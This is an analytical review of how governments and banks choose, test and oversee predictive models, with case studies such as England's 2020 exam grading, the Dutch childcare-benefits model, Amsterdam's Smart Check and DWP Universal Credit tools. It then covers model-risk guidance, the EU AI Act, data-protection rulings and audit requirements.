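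### Comparisons without randomisation

Researchers can measure how well a score predicts an outcome without randomisation, as long as the outcome is recorded for everyone and using the score hasn't changed it much. The sepsis and health-cost studies mostly met these conditions. To find out whether a model changed decisions or helped people, researchers need a credible estimate of what would have happened without it.

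A cut-off can provide a comparison group, as in Wisconsin, if people on either side of it are alike. Fogliato and colleagues rejected this method for Allegheny because the scores rose in steps, so families just above and just below a cut-off could differ in important ways. They instead compared decisions before and after the tool's launch. To check that decisions were not already changing, they compared investigation rates in 2015 and early 2016, before anyone had the tool, and found them similar.

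*Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) matched over a million similar child-maltreatment investigations from before and after 121 counties in eight states adopted risk tools. The tools reduced the number of confirmed maltreatment cases by about 1% overall. Confirmations fell among Black and Hispanic children but rose among high-risk children, and the tools did not reduce later confirmations.

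In a before-and-after study, another change, such as new management, can look like the effect of a tool. Eiermann partly addressed this by looking for a sudden shift on the date the tool was adopted. The effects also differed between counties, so results from Allegheny alone, or from the counties that ran randomised trials, may not apply elsewhere. A confirmation is the agency's own judgement, so the study can't establish whether children were safer.

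### Which models researchers get to study

All these studies depended on someone providing data. Wisconsin's education department shared its models as well as its records. Allegheny County disclosed its software fault, and Fogliato and colleagues remark that such faults are common but rarely disclosed. Hospitals could test Epic's sepsis model, even though its workings are a trade secret, because they had its scores and their own patients' records.

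Obermeyer and colleagues had access to a commercial algorithm's inputs, its scores and the outcome it predicted. They note that researchers usually lack this access and so can find a disparity but not its cause. If they had seen only the scores and the patients' health, they could have shown that Black patients were sicker at the same score, but they would have had to guess that the choice of outcome to predict was responsible.

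The published cases may give a misleading picture of how often models fail. Organisations that share their data may take more care than those that don't, so the typical model may be worse than those in the literature. But a study that finds a serious fault probably attracts more attention than one that finds a model working as intended, which would make failures seem more common than they are. Nobody has a list of all deployed models from which to draw a fair sample. Official inquiries reach some systems whose owners would not have volunteered their records, though usually only after something has gone badly wrong.

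## Official inquiries and pilot reports

Official inquiries and published pilots often explain how an organisation chose a model and who checked it. They can show how a particular review worked or failed, but not how often reviews fail, partly because organisations rarely publicise the models they abandon. England's 2020 exam grading is unusually well documented because the exams regulator, Ofqual, published its comparison of the candidate models.

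### Grades without exams

In March 2020 the UK government cancelled that summer's exams because of Covid-19. These included GCSEs, which English students usually take at 16, and A levels, which they usually take at 18 and which universities use for admissions. The government wanted calculated grades instead, with a distribution similar to that of other years.

According to Ofqual's interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), teachers estimated the grade each student would most likely have achieved in each subject and ranked the students taking it. The estimates were generous and would have raised the share of A* grades at A level from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share of grades at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would do on a good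 day.

Some schools were also more generous than others, so using the estimates unchanged would have favoured the more generous schools' students. Ofqual decided to trust teachers on how they ranked their students but not on the grades. A statistical model would predict how many of each grade a school should get, and the teachers' ranking would determine which students got them.

### Eleven candidate models

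Ofqual compared 11 ways of predicting a school's grades. Five used students' earlier exam results to predict their marks, and three used those results to predict the probability of each grade. The other three, which Ofqual called "direct centre-level performance" approaches, started from the grades that the school's previous students had achieved in the subject and adjusted them for any difference in earlier exam results between the previous students and the new ones.

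In simplified form, the direct approach predicts the share of students who reach a given grade as

*P* = *C* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

where *C* is the share of the school's past students who reached it, *q* is the share expected from national data for this year's students, *p* is the share expected for the past students, and *r* is the proportion of students whose earlier results are on record.

Suppose 20% of a school's past students got an A or A*, when national data would have predicted 23%. For this year's students, national data predict 27%. If everyone's earlier results are on record, the school's share of A and A* grades this year is 20 + (27 − 23) = 24%. In a class of 25, the six students the teacher ranked highest get an A or A*, and the seventh gets a B at best, however good their work was.

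### The test on 2019 results

The 2020 exams never took place, so Ofqual and the exam boards tested the models by using them to predict the 2019 results from earlier years' data. Their main measure was the share of students whose predicted grade exactly matched the real one. The table shows this share for the leading models and the worst one on the four A levels in the main comparison.

| Model | Biology | French | Drama | Religious studies |
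|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard direct approach (chosen) | 65.7% | 50.0% | 52.9% | 56.7% |
| Modified direct approach | 66.4% | 51.5% | 53.8% | 58.4% |
| Best mark-based model | 65.6% | 51.3% | 54.0% | 58.4% |
| Multilevel grade-based model | 65.3% | 51.2% | 53.9% | 58.2% |
| Ordinal grade-based model | 65.7% | 52.2% | 53.7% | 58.0% |
| Least accurate model | 38.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% | 33.0% |

In its summary, Ofqual says it chose the model that predicted grades most accurately without systematically affecting protected groups. However, that model ranked fifth or sixth out of 11 in all of these subjects except biology. The modified direct approach, which gives less weight to a school's history in a subject when few of its students have taken it, did better in all four A levels and all four GCSEs that Ofqual compared.

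The differences were small, between 0.1 and 1.7 percentage points. In religious studies, the modified version would have given the right grade to roughly 280 more of about 16,000 students. The direct approaches had a clearer lead over the other families in the two biggest GCSEs. In maths, the standard version was right 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the best model from another family.

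Ofqual's earlier decision about how many years of past data to use may have helped the direct approaches slightly. It made this decision before it chose a model, so that teachers would know what to expect. It tested different numbers of years on only two models, a direct one and a mark-based one. Extra years made the direct model more accurate but had mixed effects on the mark-based one. Ofqual settled on three years for A levels, partly because the direct approach already looked better.

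### Why the standard version won

The chosen model had to work for up to 157 qualifications at once, and four exam boards had to apply it in the same way. Some of the regression models failed to converge, meaning the software couldn't reach a solution. This ruled out the ordinal model, which didn't converge for GCSEs. The direct approach followed a fixed procedure, needed much less computing and was easier to explain to schools.

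These considerations left the standard and modified versions of the direct approach. Ofqual then checked whether their errors were related to the make-up of each school, including its students' sex, ethnicity, special educational needs, first language and poverty. The check covered five GCSEs and three A levels.

Most of the effects were very small, and they were usually smaller for the standard version. In GCSE English language, for example, the standard version would have underpredicted the share of passes at grade 4 or above by about 0.8 points for a school with ten percentage points more girls than average, and the modified version would have underpredicted it by about 1.4. The largest effect Ofqual highlighted was in GCSE history, where a ten-point increase in the share of White students eligible for free school meals went with an overprediction of 1.6 points.

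Ofqual chose the standard version for these reasons. This was a sensible way to settle a near-tie, and more careful than choosing the top-ranked version automatically. The bigger problems came from what the comparison did not test.

### What the comparison left out

There were no teacher rankings for 2019, so the testers ranked students by the marks they had achieved. Teachers would put some students in the wrong order, so the models that used a ranking looked more accurate in the test than they would be in 2020. All of those models had this advantage, so it probably made little difference to which model performed best.

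Even with perfect rankings, the chosen model often got grades wrong. Among the A levels, it was most accurate in history, where it gave 67.9% of students the right grade, compared with only 26.7% in Italian. In maths, it gave the wrong grade to about 33,000 of 84,000 students, and was wrong by at least two grades for about 3,300 of them.

Ofqual reported that in 51 of 55 A levels, the model was within one grade for more than 90% of students. That count leaves out schools with fewer than ten students in the subject. With all schools included, the count is 41 of 55, according to Ofqual's figures. The exclusion was partly justified because Ofqual did not plan to rely on the model for very small groups.

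For small classes, Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' estimates. This was statistically reasonable, since nobody can reliably predict the grades of five students from the results of the previous five. But the estimates were generous, so students in small classes tended to get better grades. Independent schools often have small classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.0 at comprehensives. The comparison of the 11 models did not include the small-class rule, so the equality check used to choose between the final two models could not detect this effect.

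The main accuracy measure also counted predictions that were one grade out and three grades out as equally wrong, although the difference would matter a lot to a university applicant. Ofqual reported the chosen model's accuracy within one grade for many subjects, but did not use this measure to rank the candidate models.

Ofqual also pointed out that the model's accuracy was similar to the consistency of ordinary exam marking. The comparison assumes that teachers ranked their students correctly. It also leaves out the fact that a student who doubts an exam mark can ask for the paper to be looked at again, which was impossible in 2020 because there were no papers.

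The teachers' estimates, which later replaced the model, were never among the candidates. Ofqual had no comparable estimates from 2019 to test them with.

### Results day

Students received their calculated A-level grades on 13 August 2020. The share of grades at A or above was 2.4 percentage points higher than in 2019. 96.4% of grades were within one grade of the teacher's estimate, but about 39% were lower than the estimate. Many students lost university places, and there were protests. On 17 August the government and Ofqual withdrew the calculated grades and gave students their teachers' estimates, except where the calculated grade was higher.

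The grades were withdrawn for reasons other than a mistake in the calculations. In its analysis, Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against particular groups. In A-level maths, for example, students from highly deprived areas did 0.05 of a grade worse than otherwise similar students from the least deprived areas, compared with 0.09 in 2019.

A model can keep the gaps between groups steady and still treat individuals in a way few people would accept. If nobody at a school had achieved an A* in chemistry for three years, its best student in 2020 was unlikely to get one. That may have been a good forecast on average, but students expect a grade to depend on their own work, and those who were better than their school's record had no exam to prove it.

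The withdrawal doesn't show that the teachers' estimates were more accurate. Nobody knows how the students would have done, and the estimates were far higher overall than any recent year's results.

### The statistics regulator's review

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) examined the grading models in England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. It found that the teams acted with honesty and integrity, and that many of their decisions supported public confidence. The models differed, but all four countries reissued grades based on schools' original submissions. This suggests that choosing another of Ofqual's 11 candidate models would not have saved the policy.

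The review criticized the regulators for having too much confidence in a model's ability to predict a single grade for each student in each subject while keeping national standards steady and not disadvantaging any group. The regulators did not fully explain the uncertainty in the results. They also held back full details of the method until results day, partly to avoid worrying students and influencing teachers' estimates.

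The regulators had consulted exam specialists, but there was little agreement among professional statisticians about the method, and too few outside experts had a chance to challenge it. Where tests of public opinion took place, they focused on how the grades would be calculated rather than what would happen to individuals.

Case review was also limited. The regulators mostly checked results in aggregate and expected appeals to deal with individual problems. The Office for Statistics Regulation thought it predictable that the media would focus on students whose grades were far below their teachers' estimates, and said that checks before release should have included such cases. A computer could have listed every result that differed from the teacher's estimate by two or more grades, and staff could have examined a sample to see what the cases had in common.

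The review relied on public documents and meetings with the regulators, so its explanation of the anger is an informed judgement and can't establish whether more openness or more outside experts would have made the grades acceptable. The review says that winning public confidence would have been extremely difficult with any model in these circumstances.

The Office for Statistics Regulation also worried that public bodies would now avoid even useful statistical models for fear of a similar backlash. It quoted the education secretary's promise for 2021 to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms". It still advised ministers and officials to ask first whether a model was the right approach to a problem.

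### The Dutch childcare-benefits model

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which applications for childcare benefit its staff should check. The model learned from past applications that officials had labelled correct or incorrect. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority reported that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Eligibility depended on lawful residence, which the tax authority could have checked without giving foreigners a different risk score.

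Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that an official examined the applications with the highest risk scores but received no information about why the model had scored them highly. An official in that position might conclude that something was wrong with the application and keep looking until they found it. Anyone who reviewed the model's list of inputs, however, could have asked why nationality was on it.

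Under the rules at the time, parents could have to repay their entire benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a small mistake found in a check. Tens of thousands of parents were wrongly accused of fraud or ordered to repay money, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The model was only one cause of the harm. Officials also singled out families in other ways, such as investigating everyone who used a particular childcare agency, and both the law and the courts were harsh. The inquiries therefore don't show how many families would have escaped harm if the tax authority had used a better model. A more lenient repayment rule might have helped more, since it would have protected families regardless of why officials checked them.

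### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid repeating these mistakes with Smart Check, a model meant to identify welfare applications that deserved a closer look before the city paid. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reported on the project in 2025, in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, after the city gave them access to the model and its documents.

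The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It chose a type of model that lets people see how much each input adds to a score. The model used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, but not nationality, sex or age. The city consulted outside experts and a council that represents welfare recipients, and the council opposed the project.

Although the model did not use nationality, tests showed that it wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others. To correct this, the developers changed the weight of different cases in the training data, and the gap largely disappeared in further tests.

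In 2023 the city ran a three-month pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications. The city had hoped for fewer investigations, but the model flagged more people than the existing process and was no better at picking out the applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also returned in a different form, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often than others. The city dropped the model later that year, after spending about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on an outside consultancy.

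The pilot was too small to measure bias precisely. Only some of the 1,600 applicants were flagged, and even fewer were flagged wrongly, so part of the reversal could have been chance. The applicants may also have differed from the people in the old investigations, a version of the selective-labels problem. But even without knowing the cause of the reversal, the city could see that the model had failed to deliver its main benefit.

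The Smart Check pilot is a good example of model review working, because the city tested the model on real cases, compared it with existing practice and was willing to stop. The result doesn't show that a fair welfare model is impossible or that the old process was fair. Dropping Smart Check returned the choice to caseworkers, who have their own biases.

### A live test on Universal Credit claims

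The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is now testing a model for a similar purpose on a much larger benefit, Universal Credit. This is the main payment for working-age people who are out of work or on low incomes. Since 2022, staff have checked existing claims in a programme called Targeted Case Review. According to the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*, a check may find that someone is getting too much or too little, or that there may be fraud.

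According to the DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025), staff had reviewed over a million claims under the programme by the end of March 2025, and the department was aiming for the equivalent of 5,930 full-time reviewers. In December 2024 a minister told Parliament that the department did not use algorithmic risk scores to select these claims, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024).

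*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 19 November 2026) reported that the Department for Work and Pensions was testing an AI model to help choose Universal Credit claims for review. The department says that staff will make all the decisions, while researchers warn that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

The previous month, an MP had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the figures varied by protected characteristics such as age and sex. The department replied that it did not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Both statements can be true, because a review is not a fraud investigation. But if a model chooses which claims are reviewed, and a review can lead to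 an investigation, the model can still affect who comes under suspicion.

The department already has experience with another model, which flags requests for advance payments of Universal Credit so that staff can check them. The department told Parliament that this model was about three times better than a control group at identifying high-risk requests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*. Using a control group is good practice, but the ratio alone doesn't show how many people the model flags wrongly. If 2% of requests in the control group were high-risk, about 6% of the flagged ones would be, and about 94 of every 100 flags would be wrong. If the control group's rate were 20%, about 40 of every 100 flags would be wrong.

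In a letter to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, the DWP put the direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected after the model flagged them. That is at most about £700 per rejected request. The department says its wider improvements in fraud control prevented much larger losses.

A fairness assessment also found that the model was more likely to flag people aged 35 and over, although flags for this group were less likely to be correct. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes the department's admission that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect". The department had too little data to test properly for bias by other protected characteristics. Staff reviewed the flagged requests, but the age pattern was visible only in the combined results.

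Outside bodies have reached different conclusions about the department's use of such models. The Public Accounts Committee found that it had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", quoted in Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into concerns about discrimination by nationality in advance payments. It sought assurances from the department and closed the matter in August 2026 without further action, according to IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). This is weak evidence that the model treats nationalities equally, because a regulator can decide not to act without testing the model.

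The new test could provide better evidence if the department also reviews a random sample of claims. The department could then estimate how many incorrect claims the model misses and check whether older claimants again face more reviews without good reason.

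## What guidance and law require, and what audits find

Ofqual and Amsterdam largely decided for themselves how to test their models. US banks have had official guidance on testing models since 2011 and probably have the most developed practice of model review. The EU has written duties for many other organisations, but most of those duties don't apply yet. Data-protection law is older and mainly gives people rights over a single decision, after someone else has chosen the model.

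### How US banks review models

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. It covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, such as a model that predicts which borrowers will default. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that are not based on such theory.

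Model risk, in this guidance, is the potential for adverse financial consequences from using a model. Even an accurate model can be risky if the bank uses it for the wrong purpose. How closely a bank examines a model depends largely on the model's materiality, which combines its purpose with how much business relies on it. A model that sets the terms of half the bank's loans needs a thorough review. If a model only predicts which customers will open a marketing email, the bank might just record that it exists and monitor its performance.

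This definition measures importance by the effect on the bank. Suppose a model's errors lead a bank to refuse small loans to 5,000 people who would have repaid, and the bank would have earned $100 from each. The bank loses $500,000, a small amount for a bank with $40 billion in assets, but 5,000 people go without a loan. Borrowers have to rely on other laws for protection, such as those against lending discrimination.

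The guidance relies heavily on "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the organisation to get a model changed. A validator who sees that the target is badly chosen may keep quiet if the manager launching the model also decides the validator's bonus. A validator who lacks standing may report the problem, but nobody has to act on the report.

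Validation has three main parts. Reviewers check conceptual soundness (whether the design, assumptions and data suit the model's purpose), and they may benchmark the model against others. In outcomes analysis, they compare its predictions with what happened. In ongoing monitoring, they then check whether the model gets worse as customers, products or markets change.

Outcomes analysis isn't enough on its own. It would have shown little wrong with the hospital score that predicted costs instead of illness. A review of conceptual soundness could have caught the problem if the reviewers had asked what the hospital wanted the score for. A lender's outcomes analysis is also limited by selective labels.

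The same principles apply to models that a bank buys, even if the supplier withholds the code or data. The bank should still find out how the supplier designed the model, compare its outputs with real outcomes, and keep monitoring it. A bank normally validates a model before first using it, but if the need is urgent, it may use the model before validation if it takes precautions such as limiting the model's uses.

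SR 26-2 therefore covers the choice of model and, to some extent, the decision policy, but not individual cases, since it gives a refused applicant no right to have anyone look at their file again.

### What changed from the 2011 guidance

Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from SR 26-2, because it sets no enforceable standards. They can still act if poor model management breaks a law or amounts to an unsafe practice. The 2011 text was also only guidance, but the law firm Davis Polk says examiners long treated it as if it had the force of law.

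The new guidance is also meant for fewer banks, mainly those with over $30 billion in assets. When the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the 2011 text in 2017 as its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, it generally exempted only banks with under $1 billion.

The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing, although they still expect banks to govern these systems in some way. It still covers other machine-learning models. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, said that the regulators planned to ask for information on how banks use AI. It also withdrew the office's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

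Under the 2011 text, comparison with alternatives was "a fundamental component of a sound modeling process", whereas SR 26-2 states only that testing "may include" a comparison of alternative methods. A team that built one model without comparing it with any alternative would clearly have fallen short of the 2011 text, but could argue that it had followed SR 26-2.

The older text also told banks to identify, justify and document any data proxies, a step that would expose a proxy that poorly represents the real goal. SR 26-2 has reviewers assess data selection and assumptions in general but doesn't mention proxies. The 2011 definition of model risk covered adverse consequences of any kind, including a damaged reputation, while the new definition covers only financial ones.

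The FDIC warned banks against relying too much on a model's users to find its faults. Users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them, so a sales team paid per loan would be slow to complain about a model that approves too many. SR 26-2 encourages users to engage with a model's design but leaves out this warning.

A shorter, looser text may be no worse in practice. Davis Polk reports that many people found the 2011 guidance too prescriptive but unclear in important places. Validators who spend less time on trivial models also have more time for important ones. It is hard to know whether either version worked. The regulators cite fifteen years of supervisory experience, but SR 26-2 contains no figures on how often a challenge led a bank to change a model, or whether the change helped.

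### Britain and Canada

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority asks banks to treat model risk as a discipline in its own right in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23. Its five principles deal with identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and handling a model's weaknesses. They apply only to firms with permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. For those firms, the principles cover all types of model and risk, as Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA publishes policy statement PS6/23* (2023) explains. A bank that qualifies because of its mortgage models should therefore also apply the principles to a model that screens customers for fraud.

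Canada's financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025. The guideline covers insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning.

| | United States (SR 26-2) | United Kingdom (SS1/23) | Canada (E-23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | April 2026 | May 2024 | May 2027 |
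| Aimed at | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Firms allowed to use their own models for capital requirements | All federally regulated financial institutions |
| Artificial intelligence | Covered, except generative AI and agents | No general exclusion | Expressly covered |

The British and Canadian texts also set expectations instead of detailed rules, but neither regulator has promised not to criticise firms that ignore them. The UK regulator has since updated its statement. Like SR 26-2, both texts cover the model and leave individual customers' complaints to other rules.

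### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies well beyond banks. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and access to public services. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and some fall on the deployer, which uses it. An agency that builds and uses its own model is both provider and deployer.

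The Act comes closest to addressing model choice in Annex IV, which lists the technical documentation that providers must prepare. A provider must record its key design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise, any trade-offs it made to meet the Act's requirements, and why its performance measures are appropriate. A provider that trained a model to predict the cost of care would have to record that target, and an official reading the file could ask why it hadn't chosen to predict illness instead.

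Annex IV doesn't require the provider to build several candidate models or to report how close the second-best model's performance was to the chosen model's. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which depends on the system's purpose, and the provider must state that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. A provider could meet these requirements with the first model it tried, if that model was accurate enough.

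The full documentation is for the authorities. A deployer gets the instructions, which under Article 13 must describe the system's accuracy, its known limitations and, "when appropriate", how it performs for specific persons or groups. This helps a hospital or council compare products, although suppliers can report different measures.

The bank regulators expect reviewers who can get a model changed. Article 14 of the AI Act instead requires providers to design systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. The overseers should be able to understand the system's limitations, spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse an output, and stop the system. Most of these powers concern single outputs, and none lets overseers choose another model, though someone who notices many odd results could raise a problem with the model itself.

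Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the EU's existing governance rules for financial firms.

Article 27 also requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a system. This assessment covers how the organisation plans to use the system and on whom, so it can include the decision policy as well as the model. After a decision, Article 86 entitles a person who has been significantly harmed to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but only for their individual case.

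### A later start date

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. The EU said it moved the dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time. Some of the Act's other rules have kept their original dates, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

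The high-risk rules are more lenient for older systems. If a private lender starts using a credit model in November 2027, the rules will apply to the model only if its design later changes significantly. This gives the lender a reason to launch early and then put off improvements. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design doesn't change.

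### Must a provider look for conflicting predictions?

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues argue in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) that the AI Act requires information about performance for individuals. They argue that one way to provide it is to measure how often similarly accurate models disagree about a person.

They propose training many models of similar accuracy and calculating a "conflict ratio" for each person, which is the share of models that disagree with the majority. If 120 of 200 models flag a benefit claim and 80 don't, the ratio is 80 out of 200, or 40%. The highest possible ratio is 50%. A provider would give deployers a tool to calculate the ratio for each new person, and deployers would send cases with high ratios to human reviewers.

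The legal argument depends on two passages, in Annex IV and Article 13. Frohnapfel and colleagues quote both as referring to accuracy or performance for "specific persons", but the full wording in both is "specific persons or groups of persons". A provider that reported accuracy for women, men and people over 60 could therefore reasonably say that it had complied. The researchers also state their claim more cautiously in some places than in others, writing at one point that assessments "can include" individuals and at another that the Act requires this. They acknowledge that their advice to deployers goes beyond current duties, and that the technical standards will determine much of what providers have to do.

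The technical part of the proposal is more convincing. In data on US defendants scored by COMPAS, at least one of 500 simple decision trees gave a conflicting prediction for 48% of people. An exhaustive search produced over two million near-best trees but raised the figure only to 52%. An agency could therefore find most of the conflicts without an exhaustive search.

How an agency trains the extra models matters more than how many it trains. Frohnapfel and colleagues trained 253 decision trees to predict whether people in a US survey had jobs. When all the trees used the same training records, their predictions conflicted less often than when each tree used a random resample. This suggests that the study of medical images described earlier, which changed only the random starting values of one layer, may have understated how often equally good networks give different predictions.

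The employment test also used a loose definition of "similar accuracy". The best model was right 77.6% of the time, and any model within ten percentage points counted as similar, including one that was right 68% of the time. Few organisations would consider those two equally good. A one-point margin could reduce the share of people with any conflict or leave it unchanged, but could not increase it.

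Sending disputed cases to human reviewers may also achieve little unless the reviewers can get information the models didn't have, because models often give conflicting predictions when the recorded facts don't settle the question.

If providers adopted the proposal, they would have to admit that other models were available, and the people most affected by the choice of model would have their cases reviewed more closely.

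### Data-protection law and the SCHUFA ruling

EU data-protection law already applies to most of these systems. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

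Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, organisations can avoid it by having an employee make the final decision. European regulators have tried to prevent this with guidelines that require the employee to have the authority and competence to change the result. An employee who meets that requirement may still miss a bad prediction.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU closed another loophole when it ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused someone a loan after getting a low score from SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. Had the Court agreed, the applicant could have been left with a lender that couldn't explain the score and an agency that denied having decided anything.

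The SCHUFA ruling places duties on the organisation that chose the model, but the applicant's rights still concern only their own score, so they can't demand proof that SCHUFA's model was better than the alternatives.

A second ruling, on the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria in February 2025, has the same limit. A mobile-phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of how the agency had used their data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. The agency might, for example, explain how different personal data would have changed the result, but it would not have to explain how a different model would have changed it.

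Article 35 of the GDPR bears more directly on the choice of system. It requires an organisation to carry out an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The organisation must consider whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. That should at least prompt someone to ask whether a simpler system would do, though the article doesn't require a comparison of candidate models.

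### The UK's rules on automated decisions

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, with tighter restrictions for sensitive data such as health records. In individual cases, the organisation must tell people about such decisions, let them comment and contest the result, and provide human intervention if asked.

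The rules may do little for people whom a model selects for a check. In the Department for Work and Pensions' test on Universal Credit, staff will make all decisions about the claims the model selects. If their involvement is meaningful, the final decisions fall outside the rules. The selection is automated, but it is less clear that being chosen for a review counts as a significant decision.

Equality law can apply to the model more directly. In 2020, the Court of Appeal found in Ed Bridges's case against South Wales Police that the force had not done enough to check whether its facial-recognition software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept details of the training data secret, but the court did not accept this as an excuse. Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased. British public bodies therefore have a duty to check for possible discrimination before they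 rely on a model they have bought, although the ruling doesn't specify how much testing is enough.

### Hiring audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is one of the few laws that require an outside audit of a predictive tool. Employers that use an automated tool to replace or substantially assist their judgement in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

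The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the impact ratio for women is 21 divided by 30, or 0.70. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it would let an employer publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool. It also doesn't require the auditor to check whether the tool picks good employees. The audit therefore covers only one aspect of the model, and a published summary doesn't show that anyone considered an alternative.

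Few employers have published even that. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because some may not have used such tools, and an employer can decide for itself that its tool doesn't "substantially assist" its judgement. An outsider can't tell these employers from those that ignored the law, which is the problem the title describes.

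The city's own checks seem to have missed many potential violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Both figures concern whether employers carried out and published audits, not whether the tools became fairer.

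### Public registers and government audits

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. These can help outsiders ask questions about a model, but only if departments fill them in. The UK government made its register mandatory for central departments in 2024. By January 2025 it contained 33 records, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025).

For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they used. They reported 433, of which about 5% were in the public register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using. Since they reported this themselves, the true position could well be worse. Many of the systems were experiments or internal tools, so not all the unregistered ones make decisions about people.

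The same court's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) is better evidence because the auditors examined each algorithm against a list of requirements. Six of the nine failed to meet at least one basic requirement. The police, for example, had not checked for bias in a system that predicted where crime would occur. Nine algorithms are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but the audit found gaps in the review of models that a register entry could easily have left out.

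### What supervisors learn from financial firms

Financial supervisors have mostly relied on questionnaires. For *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 118 firms answered questions from the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Three-quarters of the firms already used AI. About 55% of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. When asked how well they understood the AI they used, 34% of firms said completely and 46% said only partially.

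The last answer matters for effective challenge, because a firm can't properly question a model it only partly understands. But the survey doesn't show which models the firms partly understood, and a partial understanding of a writing assistant is less worrying than a partial understanding of a credit model.

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, a financial regulator, reviewed 624 uses of AI by 23 banks, insurers and other licensed firms for its report *Beware the gap* (2024). Nearly half of the firms had no policy that dealt with fairness or bias towards consumers. This is mainly evidence about written policies, since a firm without one may still test for bias and a firm with one may not follow it.

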